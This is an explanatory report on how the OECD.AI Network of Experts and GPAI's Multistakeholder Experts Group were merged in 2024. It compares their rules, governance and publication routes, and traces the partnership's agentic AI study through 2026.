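# The merger of the OECD.AI Network of Experts and the GPAI Multistakeholder Experts Group

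## The two expert bodies before July 2024

In July 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) combined their AI work in one partnership, which kept the GPAI name. Under the agreement, the OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI) and GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG) were to become a single expert community. Both bodies of outside experts dated from 2020 and relied on unpaid volunteers, but they differed in who chose the experts, who chaired them and who was responsible for what they wrote.

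### The OECD, its AI Principles and GPAI

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 member countries, based in Paris, that compares national policies and sets common standards. Its standard for AI is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the OECD revised it in 2023 and 2024. It has two halves. Five principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

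- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Five recommendations to governments follow. They cover research investment, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. None of this is legally binding, but countries that sign up make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

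GPAI began as a separate initiative. Canada and France proposed it, and fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) said the partnership would seek to bridge the gap between theory and practice by supporting research and applied work. The founders based the partnership on the OECD's Principles and placed its secretariat at the OECD. Centres in Montreal and Paris, later joined by one in Tokyo, supported the experts. On launch day the OECD (2020) said that GPAI's research and pilot projects would strengthen the evidence for OECD policy analysis, which would in turn inform GPAI's discussions.

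### ONE AI: a network of advisers

ONE AI grew out of the group that did the groundwork for the Principles. In May 2018 the OECD committee in charge of digital policy, now called the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to bring in outside experts. More than 50 of them met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee drew on their final document when it drafted the Recommendation. The committee was pleased with this method and agreed in July 2019 to create a lasting network. ONE AI first met in February 2020, and the committee then renewed the network's mandate every year.

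The network started small, with close ties to government. *The OECD Network of Experts on AI* (Murray, 2020) describes a body of over 70 members in three working groups. Its first chair, Adam Murray, was a US State Department official, and the chair came from the parent committee to keep the network aligned with the OECD. By April 2024, the network had over 400 experts in six groups (OECD, 2024).

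The OECD's terms of reference for ONE AI date from July 2024, the month of the merger, but still describe a separate network serving the OECD, so they are a fair record of the network's rules just before it merged. The network's expert groups were advisory. They were not official OECD bodies, made no official decisions and could not issue guidance in the OECD's name.

Each OECD member country could nominate up to two experts per group as members. Four recognised stakeholder bodies, representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community, could also nominate people. The group's co-chairs decided whether to invite each nominee. The co-chairs and the Secretariat (the OECD staff who coordinated the network) could also invite specialists directly to fill a gap in expertise or correct an imbalance. Some participants were members and others observers, but the difference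 mattered only when a meeting room was too small for everyone.

Membership lasted one year, after which the co-chairs reviewed each expert's interest, attendance and contribution, and whether the group still needed that expertise. Under the terms, experts were expected to use their own judgement, whatever the interests of the organisation that had nominated them. Most places were nonetheless tied to a job, so an expert who changed employer had to tell the Secretariat and the nominating body, which could name a replacement.

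Each group met online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and the terms set a minimum commitment of roughly two and a half hours a month. The OECD did not pay the experts fees and generally did not cover their travel. The Secretariat selected at least two co-chairs for each group after consulting member countries and other experts, and expected the co-chairs to contribute three to five hours a month.

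When a group had to agree on a recommendation or a report, its co-chairs aimed for full consensus, which meant that nobody spoke against it. They could instead accept rough consensus, loosely defined as a "broad majority" of at least 50% plus one, so a group split almost evenly could meet the test. If the group failed to reach even rough consensus, the Secretariat could still use the discussion in a report, provided it described the disagreement neutrally. The Secretariat, rather than the experts, drafted the reports and had to reflect the group's deliberations accurately.

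The advice went to the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), an official OECD body under the Digital Policy Committee. Governments nominate its members, who are mostly the national officials responsible for AI policy, according to the OECD's *About AIGO*. AIGO directs the OECD's programme of work on AI policy, and ONE AI's groups contributed to that programme through AIGO. The committee created AIGO in 2022 by turning ONE AI's group on national AI policies into a formal working party. The acronym can be confusing in older documents, because the OECD's timeline also uses it for the expert group of 2018 and 2019.

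### The MEG: experts with seats and votes

The MEG consisted of all the experts GPAI had formally appointed. Its last full set of rules before the merger was GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which ministers approved in Tokyo that November. Experts served as individuals, represented no country or employer, and did not have to come from a GPAI member country. They served renewable three-year terms.

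Each GPAI member could nominate up to three experts to the Multistakeholder Experts Group, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply directly with a CV and a statement of interest. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) recorded the intake of the first self-nominated experts, a group of 15, that year. In either case, the Executive Council, on which every member government sat, appointed experts on the Steering Committee's recommendation.

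The rules capped the number of experts at six times the number of members. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 29 members, which gives a cap of 174. If every member used all three of its nominations, they would fill 87 places, or half. The rest would be open to self-nominated experts, which fits the stated aim of balancing the two kinds of nomination.

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) put the MEG's membership at 150 experts, below its ceiling. Of these, 56% came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from government and 2% from trade unions. A third were women. GPAI acknowledged that it needed more experts from poorer countries.

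The MEG's experts elected their chair each year by majority vote, and government experts could not stand. The chair also co-chaired the Steering Committee, where experts and governments each held six of the twelve seats. Contested decisions there needed a two-thirds majority. When all twelve members voted, that meant eight votes, so neither side could win without at least two votes from the other. ONE AI's experts had no comparable powers. Their co-chairs could attend AIGO to present work or give advice, but could not vote.

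Governments kept control of the agenda. Ministers approved the themes, and the Executive Council approved the annual work plan and could close a working group. Within those limits, each working group elected its own co-chairs, proposed projects and chose at least three experts to lead each one. All the project leads had to approve the finished report. Member governments could comment on drafts, but the rules did not require their approval. The group's experts were solely responsible for the text, and every publication had to state whose views it contained and that they were not the OECD's.

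### Advice on policy, and applied projects

The two bodies had different rules because they had different purposes. ONE AI existed to improve the OECD's own policy work, so OECD staff drafted the reports and officials received them. For example, the network developed a framework for classifying AI systems, which the OECD published in 2022 after public comment.

Under its terms of reference, GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and putting the Principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and to stay out of national defence. Its working groups could produce datasets and software tools as well as reports. In 2023 the MEG delivered 18 projects.

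In practice the distinction was less clear. GPAI's experts could make practical recommendations, and when generative AI became a political concern in early 2023, member governments went to them for analysis. The MEG held a town hall that May, where experts answered governments' questions on regulation, copyright and liability. Inma Martinez, then chair of the MEG, wrote in the 2023 annual report that some of the group's work had gone into "Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not say which ones, so the claim is hard to check.

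| | ONE AI | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advice for OECD policy work | Applied projects |
| Size | Over 400 (April 2024) | 150 (2023), with a ceiling of 174 |
| Routes in | Nomination by countries or stakeholder bodies; invitation by co-chairs or Secretariat | Nomination by GPAI members; self-nomination |
| Term | One year, renewable | Three years, renewable |
| Expected time | At least 2.5 hours a month | 6 to 8 hours a month |
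| Leadership | Secretariat selects group co-chairs | Experts elect the MEG chair and group co-chairs |
| Decisions in groups | Full or rough consensus | Two-thirds majority |
| Formal power | None | Six of twelve Steering Committee seats |
| Reports | Secretariat drafts them | Experts approve them and bear sole responsibility |

On paper, the MEG was much more independent than ONE AI, and it asked for about three times as much of its members' time. But ONE AI was better placed to influence policy, because its advice went straight into the work programme of a body of officials who write national AI policy, whereas a GPAI report carried only the authority of the experts who had signed it.

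### The ten groups of June 2024

In the concept note that set out the merger, dated 26 June 2024, GPAI (2024) listed ten groups then in existence. Six belonged to ONE AI:

- **AI risk and accountability** looked for common ground among the many methods of assessing AI risk.
- **AI incidents** worked on definitions and a reporting framework for cases in which AI causes harm.
- **Compute and climate** helped the OECD to measure how much AI computing capacity countries have.
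- **AI futures** studied where generative AI and its successors might lead. The OECD formed it in April 2023.
- **AI index** was building a way to measure trustworthy AI across countries. It dated from September 2023.
- **AI, data and privacy** connected AI specialists with the data protection community. It was the newest, from early 2024.

The other four were GPAI's working groups:

- **Responsible AI**, which the Montreal centre supported. In February 2022 it absorbed a subgroup on pandemic response, as the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* records.
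- **Data governance**, also with support from Montreal.
- **The future of work**, which the Paris centre supported.
- **Innovation and commercialisation**, also with support from Paris.

GPAI still had the four themes its founders announced in June 2020. ONE AI had changed far more. None of its three original groups remained under its original name, and half of its six groups were little more than a year old.

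### Where the two bodies overlapped

Judging by their titles, the two bodies' groups overlapped only partly. Both bodies had a group concerned with data, and responsible AI covers some of the same ground as risk and accountability. GPAI said on its website that some of its working group experts also contributed to ONE AI, and an earlier version of the OECD's page on the network counted GPAI among the initiatives with representatives in it. For example, GPAI's *Responsible AI* page lists Francesca Rossi of IBM as co-chair of that working group, and she also co-chaired ONE AI's group on AI futures. The futures group had 54 experts when it first met in July 2023, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). Neither organisation appears to have published a count of the experts they shared.

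Under GPAI's rules, the OECD was a permanent observer, and its staff could attend any GPAI meeting and contribute to the discussion. The OECD also had a standing invitation to take part in every expert working group, so that GPAI's experts would know what the OECD was doing and "avoid duplication of the OECD's Programme of Work". GPAI's secretariat, which was housed at the OECD, briefed AIGO on the scope and direction of GPAI's projects.

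The duty was one-way, since ONE AI's terms of reference did not invite GPAI to its groups in return. They mentioned GPAI's meetings only as convenient occasions for ONE AI's experts to meet in person.

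## The 2024 agreement and how far it has been carried out

The merger grew out of the need to replace a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat. The memorandum was due to expire in December 2023. GPAI's members spent part of that year negotiating a successor but failed to agree on one, so they extended the existing arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to find a lasting model. GPAI's concept note, the main record of what happened next, gives no reason for the failure.

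### How GPAI chose the OECD

In December 2023, GPAI's ministers were still promising to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". They also backed a small working group on its future. Eighteen members took part at first, and the group met five times between January and May 2024. In March it put two options to the Executive Council:

- keep GPAI's governance as it was, with a secretariat outside the OECD;
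- create a joint body with the OECD that would keep the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March. It asked that the new arrangement preserve GPAI's identity, include a wide range of countries, serve its members and make it easy to work with experts. The note does not record which members preferred which option, or how close the decision was.

On 4 June the Executive Council approved the plan on condition that the text include a clearer explanation of the role of GPAI's Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. One member then asked for clearer wording on the equal standing of all members and on control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as consent. The hosting arrangement was due to end two days after that deadline.

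Ministers announced GPAI's integrated partnership with the OECD at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. In the New Delhi Declaration, which set out the partnership, they also recalled the promise of an independent identity for GPAI (GPAI, 2024). OECD (2024) put the membership at 44 countries, made up of the OECD's 38 members and six GPAI countries outside it.

### Money, structure and mission

Cost was one motive. GPAI members had each been contributing EUR 54,000 a year to the secretariat. In the new partnership, the OECD's core budget would cover most of the cost, and only members that did not already pay into that budget would owe an annual fee, initially EUR 20,000. Most GPAI members belonged to the OECD, so they would pay nothing extra. If all six countries outside the OECD paid, their fees would total EUR 120,000 a year. According to the note, running one secretariat instead of two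 would also save money.

The Washington think tank Brookings published the commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* on 20 September 2024. It blamed GPAI's troubles on its structure, budget and mission, and predicted that the merger would fix all three.

On structure, the complaint was that the Centres in Montreal and Paris ran all the substantive work, so other member countries felt little ownership of it and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute. The point about the OECD is overstated, since GPAI's rules gave it a standing invitation to every working group. On budget, Brookings noted that governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover. The commentary estimated that any new international body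 needs at least US$5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

Brookings considered the confusion over GPAI's mission the most basic problem. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy. Governments, including those of the United States and some large European countries, insisted that policy was for officials and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use, while ONE AI was helping the OECD define and classify AI systems.

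This diagnosis of the mission is persuasive, because GPAI's terms steered its experts away from policy even as member governments asked them for policy analysis. The merger was a weaker remedy for the structural problem. It kept the Centres, which their own countries still fund, and the number of them had just grown. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) opened the Tokyo Centre on 1 July 2024, according to its slides on the Centre's activities, *GPAI東京専門家支援センターの活動について* (2024). But the OECD Secretariat would now coordinate all the experts.

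When the Plenary, the partnership's main decision-making body, first met in November 2024, some OECD countries raised concerns about how members would adopt the 2025 work plan and how fast they would carry it out, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024). Members put off the final version of the plan for further consultation. The Belgrade Declaration of 4 December (GPAI, 2024) still referred to a "continued effort to drive consensus on its new model". In it, ministers also confirmed that the partnership's name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". This shows that members had left a good deal unsettled in July, but it doesn't amount to opposition to the merger itself.

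### What "merger" meant for the experts

The ministers' commitment takes up part of one paragraph in the New Delhi Declaration. They undertook to merge the MEG and ONE AI, along with their existing groups, into "a single expert community of the partnership". The detail is in the concept note, which GPAI annexed to the declaration:

- **Status.** The community is an informal group that advises the partnership on policy, research and technical questions.
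- **Entry.** Members of the partnership nominate experts. The Secretariat may also invite people, to achieve a broad mix of disciplines, stakeholders, regions and genders.
- **Timing.** Nominations are open all year and follow the needs of the work programme.
- **Length of service.** The note does not foresee time limits on experts' participation.
- **Institutions.** The three Centres are a core part of the community, and each member may designate national AI institutes to take part.

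These rules are closer to ONE AI's than to the MEG's. Both ONE AI and the new community are informal, and OECD staff can bring people into either. The note includes neither the MEG's limit on numbers nor formal appointment by governments. It also doesn't specify who may reject a nominee, how many people a country may nominate or how an expert can lose a place. The whole passage describes what "would" happen, and the transitional measures depended on later agreement about operational details.

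Three cases show how much this leaves open.

An expert who had nominated herself to the MEG and was serving in July 2024 presumably joined the new community, because the whole MEG was to become part of it. The note does not state this explicitly. It provides for merging the two bodies and their groups, but promises their experts only information about the new partnership. Self-nomination is not among the listed routes for newcomers, who now need a government nomination or an invitation from the Secretariat. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* invites people to write in and contribute to the Centres' projects, but does not say that contributing makes someone a member of the community.

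Suppose GPAI appointed an expert in November 2022 for a three-year term ending in November 2025. The absence of time limits suggests he could stay on after that date. But the note has no rule for converting existing terms, so one could also argue that his appointment ended then. The same gap affects ONE AI's experts, who held their places for a year at a time.

A researcher from Kenya, which is outside the partnership, could have applied to the MEG directly. Under the note, she can join the merged group only if a member government nominates her or the OECD Secretariat invites her. Kenya's government cannot nominate her because it is not a member. A member government could perhaps do so, since the note does not limit members to nominating their own nationals. The note gives regional balance as one of the reasons for the Secretariat to invite experts.

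### The promised transition

The concept note set out four steps for the rest of 2024:

- inform every expert in the MEG and ONE AI about the new partnership;
- have the Secretariat assess the structure of the expert groups, in consultation with the Steering Group, and correct gaps and duplication;
- restart the groups' meetings in September;
- update the Plenary on the experts' work before the end of the year.

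There is only indirect evidence for the first. Some time after the July announcement, OECD used an undated notice at the top of its *Expert Group on AI Incidents* page to tell visitors that ONE AI and GPAI's experts "are forming a new expert community" and to ask them to "stay tuned". Neither organisation appears to have published a message to the experts, although the Secretariat may well have emailed them.

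Meetings did restart, and the earliest on record was on 10 October. NICT reported that experts met that day in GPAI's SAFE project, which looks for practical ways to assure the safety of generative AI. According to NICT, experts from GPAI and the OECD side met each other for the first time on 14 November, the day after the Plenary closed, and had a lively discussion of projects for 2025. ONE AI's group on AI futures also met that day, in a session open to GPAI delegates and the "broader OECD-GPAI Expert Community" (OECD, 2025).

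The Plenary probably received at least part of the update. The November meeting reviewed progress on the 2024 work plan, and the Tokyo Centre gave an interim report on SAFE. The Council, the partnership's ministerial meeting, received a fuller update on 4 December, when the experts' activities had their own agenda item. GPAI (2025) records that the heads of the three Centres gave that presentation and mentions no contribution from the co-chairs of any expert group.

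The review of the groups has the fewest visible results of any step. No assessment of gaps and duplication appears to be public, although participants at the futures group's November meeting warned against duplication because GPAI already had so many projects under way. Two years later, the menu on the OECD.AI website still listed all four of GPAI's old working groups beside the OECD's own topics, for example above the OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (4 December 2026). The menu had separate entries for "Data Governance" and "AI, Data & Privacy", and for "Responsible AI" and "AI Risk & Accountability". This is weak evidence that the groups were still separate, since a page can stay online after its group has ended, but if the Secretariat did combine any of them, it did not update the public list.

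Officials described the state of the merger differently. At the December 2024 Council, the Serbian minister in the chair said that the July announcement had already brought the experts together in a single community. OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (2025), the OECD.AI team's review of 2024, called the partnership's launch the team's most significant milestone but did not mention merging the expert groups. OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* described a May 2025 workshop in Tokyo as taking place in "the transitional year GPAI is undergoing". The minister was probably referring to the decision to merge, since much of the practical work remained to be done.

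### The Plenaries of 2025 and 2026

The Plenary met again in June and November 2025 and in June 2026. NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes progress on that year's work plan as the main business of the June 2025 meeting. The most detailed public accounts of the meetings come from the Tokyo Centre and mention no decision about the expert groups, though they concentrate on the Centre's own projects and could have left one out. Ministers did not raise the matter publicly either. The co-chairs' statement from the Council's February 2026 meeting in New Delhi (GPAI, 2026) stressed the partnership's success and listed its main projects, but did not discuss how the experts were organised.

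The accounts do show the two sides working together on a study of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Yuko Harayama, the head of the Tokyo Centre, proposed the study at the futures group's meeting in November 2024, and the Centre and the OECD Secretariat took it on jointly. A year later they held a workshop for the expert community, where participants suggested covering more countries and topics, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). By June 2026 the Centre had interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries. Harayama presented the case studies to the Plenary, and Merve Hickok, an adviser to the Centre, presented the findings to the expert community, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026).

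A GPAI Centre had thus brought an idea to one of ONE AI's groups, developed it with OECD staff and reported back to experts from both sides. This was a real change from earlier years, when GPAI and the OECD only observed each other's work. The collaboration required shared projects and meetings, but the partnership did not have to decide who belonged to the community or on what terms.

### The old rules are still on display

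On 17 July 2024, two weeks after ministers announced the merger, the OECD posted terms of reference for its Network of Experts (ONE AI), under which experts hold their places for one year. The OECD still offered this document for download in March 2026, and no replacement covering the merged community appears to be public.

The OECD's website therefore links to two sets of rules. For full details of the partnership's structure, *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* refers readers to the concept note, under which participation is open-ended. The menu entry "Community of Experts", described as experts who "advise GPAI and contribute to its work", leads to a page about AIGO and ONE AI. On that page, the OECD still said in mid-2026 that delegations renew or replace their experts every year.

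The concept note and the Community of Experts page can be reconciled on length of service. "No time limits" may mean only that there is no maximum, so an expert could stay for as long as the yearly renewals continued. The rules on nomination are harder to reconcile. Under the concept note, every member of the partnership nominates experts on an equal footing. The Community of Experts page limits that right to OECD members, partner countries of the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, the European Commission and four stakeholder bodies. Under those rules, a GPAI country outside these categories could not nominate anyone, yet the OECD requires countries that want to join GPAI to show that they can nominate knowledgeable experts.

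An earlier version of the OECD page named GPAI among the outside initiatives with representatives in ONE AI. The later version omits GPAI, which makes sense if GPAI is no longer an outside body, but it keeps the same nomination rules.

Individual profiles add little evidence. The OECD labels one member of the groups on AI incidents and on risk and accountability a "Former ONE AI participant" but gives no date or reason. The expert may have changed jobs, declined to renew or lost their place at a yearly review. The label could also mean that the OECD now regards ONE AI as having ended, but one profile is not enough to establish that.

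On this evidence, the OECD probably still runs the former ONE AI groups under ONE AI's terms and treats the concept note as a general statement of intent. It is unclear which terms apply to former MEG experts.

### How many experts there are

The OECD puts the size of the community at "over 500" AI specialists on its web page about GPAI, but at "240+ experts" on its page about the Centres.

The larger figure is consistent with the merger, since ONE AI's 400 or more experts and the MEG's 150 add up to more than 550, before subtracting people who belonged to both or have left. The page is fairly recent, since it lists 46 member countries plus the European Union, a total that includes Malta and Saudi Arabia, which ministers welcomed as new members in February 2026.

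The OECD does not explain whom the smaller figure includes. It describes the whole partnership as "bringing together 44 countries and 240+ experts", but ONE AI alone had far more people than that, and the MEG's rules allowed at most 174 members. The figure most likely counts people who work with the Centres, which claim their own international community of experts on *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI*, a page by CEIMIA, the Montreal Centre. The figure may also be out of date, since the country count beside it is.

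"Over 500" is therefore the better estimate of the community's formal membership, but probably far fewer are active at any one time. The OECD reports that 166 of ONE AI's experts took part in its 2024 survey on risk thresholds for advanced AI, which is at most about four in ten of the network.

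## How experts' work reaches governments

The concept note of June 2024 splits the partnership into a governance layer, in which member governments make decisions, and an expert layer, which advises them. Experts can get their work to governments either by contributing to a report that governments must approve before publication or by running a project outside the official programme of work, under a related brand and with funding from elsewhere.

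### Who decides what

The Plenary holds most of the power. It meets at least twice a year, and every member government has an equal say. Under GPAI's concept note, the Plenary draws up the programme of work and the budget, decides on new members, and approves and declassifies the partnership's reports ("declassify" is the OECD's term for approving a document for publication). Members decide by consensus, at a meeting or in writing between meetings, so a single government can hold up a report by objecting to it.

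The Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions but takes none itself. Each year the Plenary picks some of the member governments to sit on the Steering Group, which meets more often than the Plenary, perhaps once a month. Ministers meet in the Council, normally once a year, to set the general direction of the programme of work and endorse the Plenary's decisions, for example by launching a report. The government that chairs the Plenary also chairs the Steering Group and the Council, alone or with a co-chair.

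The co-chairs of the expert groups and the three Centres attend the Plenary as observers, so they can speak but have no part in decisions. Representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community have the same status. All of them also have seats on the Steering Group, where they can propose agenda items, including new projects. This is probably the experts' best chance to influence the programme, because governments have not yet settled what to work on.

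Under the note, the Steering Group for the last months of 2024 included 15 countries, the European Union, each Centre and the co-chairs of all ten expert groups. If every group had two co-chairs, the experts and Centres outnumbered the governments 23 to 16. This majority mattered less because the Steering Group did not vote.

It is unclear whether the co-chairs still sit on the Steering Group. The OECD's 2026 summary of the partnership's governance lists the group's members as member governments, business, civil society and the Centres. That list may be incomplete, since it also omits trade unions and the technical community, and the summary refers readers to the concept note for full details. But the note also allowed for changes to the co-chairs' role as the expert groups developed. No list of the Steering Group's current members appears to be public.

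### How a report gets published

The concept note sets out these steps for a report, paper or technical framework:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, in line with the programme of work.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the outline, which the Secretariat may have revised by then.
4. The Secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
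5. The Plenary comments on the document or, if it is ready, approves and declassifies it.
6. The Secretariat publishes it on GPAI's web page with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Experts therefore have a say in the text at several stages, but OECD staff write it and governments decide whether to publish it. The note also asks the Secretariat to ensure "ownership of the outputs by integrated partnership members". Under GPAI's old rules, the experts had ownership, and every report had to name those who had approved it.

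The Plenary sees a report at least twice, and its meetings have so far been five to seven months apart. A report therefore needs at least that long to get from outline to approval, unless members deal with one of the steps in writing.

The note does not explain what experts can do if they disagree with changes that governments request. If ONE AI's terms of reference still apply, experts have few options. Under those terms, the OECD expects experts not to disclose a group's discussions or documents, or use them for other purposes. An expert who thought governments had weakened a report could criticise the published version but could not release the earlier draft for comparison. A group also should not reopen a question after the comment period closes, unless its members agree that new information justifies it.

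According to the OECD, experts at the futures group's November 2024 meeting asked for a clear process for handling internal disputes and for publications that could reflect them. Another expert suggested collecting everyone's opinions and publishing the distribution instead of seeking consensus. This would show readers where experts disagreed, but it would reveal less about disputes between experts and governments, since the Plenary would still have to approve the publication.

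Events and online tools go through fewer steps. The Secretariat informs the Steering Group and the Plenary of an event and sends the Plenary a summary afterwards. For a database or other online tool, it asks both bodies for comments before the launch, and the note lists no formal approval step. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes one such tool, a searchable guide to policy options and examples that the OECD released under the GPAI name.

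### Projects outside the programme

The second route, set out in an annex to the concept note, allows experts to carry out projects outside the programme of work or alongside it, with or without help from the Centres. Experts send their proposal to members through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of the brand. The results appear under an affiliated brand whose design resembles GPAI's but differs enough to show that governments have not approved the work. The projects receive no money from the partnership's budget.

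The annex does not specify what happens if a government objects. A right to comment is weaker than a right to refuse, but a Centre might well hesitate to go ahead if a member objected strongly. GPAI's old terms were clearer about collaborations that involved significant outside money or support. A Centre had to notify governments of these in advance, and a single objection was enough to stop one.

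The Centres can also take a practical project to the Plenary. Its results can carry the GPAI brand if the Plenary reviews and approves them.

In practice, the second route has become the Centres' main work, under the name GPAI Associated Projects. The OECD lists four kinds of activity on its page about the Centres: workshops where experts and governments tackle a specific problem, a lab for exploratory research, an incubator that helps promising projects grow, and an academy for training. The lab, incubator and academy were only proposals when members approved the concept note.

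The Centres are supporting nine Associated Projects under their 2026 work plan, and the OECD describes seven of them. Two of the seven concern data sharing. The other five cover mentoring for teams that build AI systems, research on AI at work, student exchanges, multilingual AI, and a platform for good practices.

One of the data projects, VIADUCT, brings together organisations that hold data and developers who want to train AI on it. The two sides often fail to agree because data holders see legal risk and little reward. VIADUCT draws on technology, economics and law to look for lawful arrangements that give data holders a reason to share. The project plans to produce reports based on specific cases for policymakers and companies.

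The MEG's working group on the future of work started the student project in 2021, and the project continued under a new brand after the merger. It now involves all three Centres. The Montreal Centre runs an activity called SimuvAction, the Paris Centre runs a competition called the AI Grand Challenge, and the Tokyo Centre organises field research by students. Participants meet online and alongside GPAI events, and produce reports, videos and policy briefs.

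The OECD says that Associated Projects inform GPAI's policy discussions and help members reach consensus, but it gives no example of a project influencing a decision. The other data project has the most direct link to governments, with workshops planned for 2026 to help GPAI members share public-sector data responsibly.

### Agentic AI, from proposal to paper

Agentic AI is the best-documented case of a subject that moved from an expert meeting to a ministerial statement. The study that Yuko Harayama of the Tokyo Centre proposed in November 2024 was one of three projects for 2025 that she put to the futures group:

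- analyse the benefits and risks of agentic AI, and develop a framework for classifying such systems by their characteristics;
- take stock of "red lines", or limits on the use of AI, in high-risk industries and identify limits that are technically achievable and politically feasible;
- explore ways to make AI safe by design, including a repository of tools and good practices.

The experts and GPAI's members were reviewing the same proposals in parallel. The experts agreed that agentic AI was a relevant topic but wanted a clear definition and scope. They pointed out that a language model with plugins can affect the outside world whether or not it counts as an agent. One participant suggested updating the OECD's existing framework for classifying AI systems instead of creating a new one.

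On 13 February 2026, the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI with the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 of the sources the paper reviewed on AI agents refer to objectives and outputs, but only four refer to data and input.

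The paper distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI, terms that people often use interchangeably. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over a longer period with little supervision. By these definitions, a program that books a flight is an AI agent, while a group of programs that plans a conference and rearranges it when a speaker cancels is agentic AI. The paper also describes four levels of autonomy, from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act without any human involvement.

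The paper covers only part of Harayama's proposal. It provides the definitions the experts had wanted, but it is mainly descriptive and leaves a fuller classification of agentic systems to later work.

PPC Land reports that two OECD officials, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, prepared the paper. Delegates discussed it at the November 2025 Plenary, and more than 190 experts discussed it at a workshop. Sixteen national delegations commented on it, as did bodies representing business and civil society. The delegations included Brazil and Singapore, which are outside the OECD, and Saudi Arabia, which ministers welcomed into GPAI a week after the paper came out.

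*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD blog post on the paper, instead credits an "Expert Group on Agentic AI" with developing it. The two accounts are compatible if staff wrote the text and the group advised them, as planned in the concept note. The group is evidently new, since it is not among the ten in the note or in the menu of topics on the OECD's AI website.

It is harder to establish who approved the paper. Its reference code, DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2025)/18/FINAL, identifies it as a GPAI document, and the discussion in the Plenary fits the first route. But the code does not show who approved the paper, and PPC Land's detailed account of the credits does not mention an approval.

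The OECD's catalogue labels *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* a working paper. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the preceding paper in the same series, also has a GPAI code, and its authors thank nine delegations and the futures group for their contributions. Yet it opens with a warning that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or of GPAI's member countries. If the agentic AI paper has the same status, governments commented on it and may have cleared it for publication, but they did not adopt its conclusions.

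Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February, a week after the paper was published. The co-chairs' statement lists "continuing analysis of emerging AI developments, including agentic AI" among the ministers' priorities (GPAI, 2026), but it does not mention the paper or Harayama's proposal. The close timing is weak evidence that the paper influenced the ministers, because the OECD (2026) released it as part of a series for the India AI Impact Summit, and the Council met alongside that summit.

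The ministers did not list either of Harayama's other proposals by name. One of their priorities, expanding the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, resembles the repository she suggested, but their statement does not connect the two.

The paper's definitions also reached officials less directly. Inria (2026), the French research institute that hosts the Paris Centre, cited them alongside several others in its own policy paper on agentic AI. Inria says this policy paper formed part of the discussions of the G7's Digital and Technology Working Group under the French presidency, but that does not show that officials adopted the definitions.

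### The argument over independence

The new arrangement clearly reduces the formal power of former GPAI experts, who lost their elected chair, their Steering Committee votes and the final say over their reports.

Former ONE AI experts, who were more numerous, had none of these powers, so seats in the Plenary and on the Steering Group improve their position.

The case for GPAI's old model is that experts could publish findings that governments disliked. For example, a group might find that police forces in several member countries were using facial recognition in ways that conflicted with the OECD AI Principles. Under the old rules, those governments could comment on the draft, but the experts could publish it anyway. Now any one of those governments could block the report in the Plenary. The experts could try again with an Associated Project, but they would need to find the money, and the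 report would lack the partnership's approval.

The experts' earlier independence was limited, however, because governments approved the annual work plan and could have stopped such a project before it began. The right to publish also did not guarantee that any official would read the result.

Supporters of the new model can argue that officials are more likely to use a report they helped shape. Brookings' account of the old GPAI supports this, since it describes experts and governments disagreeing about the experts' role. Sixteen delegations contributed to the agentic AI paper, so at least some officials in those governments know what is in it.

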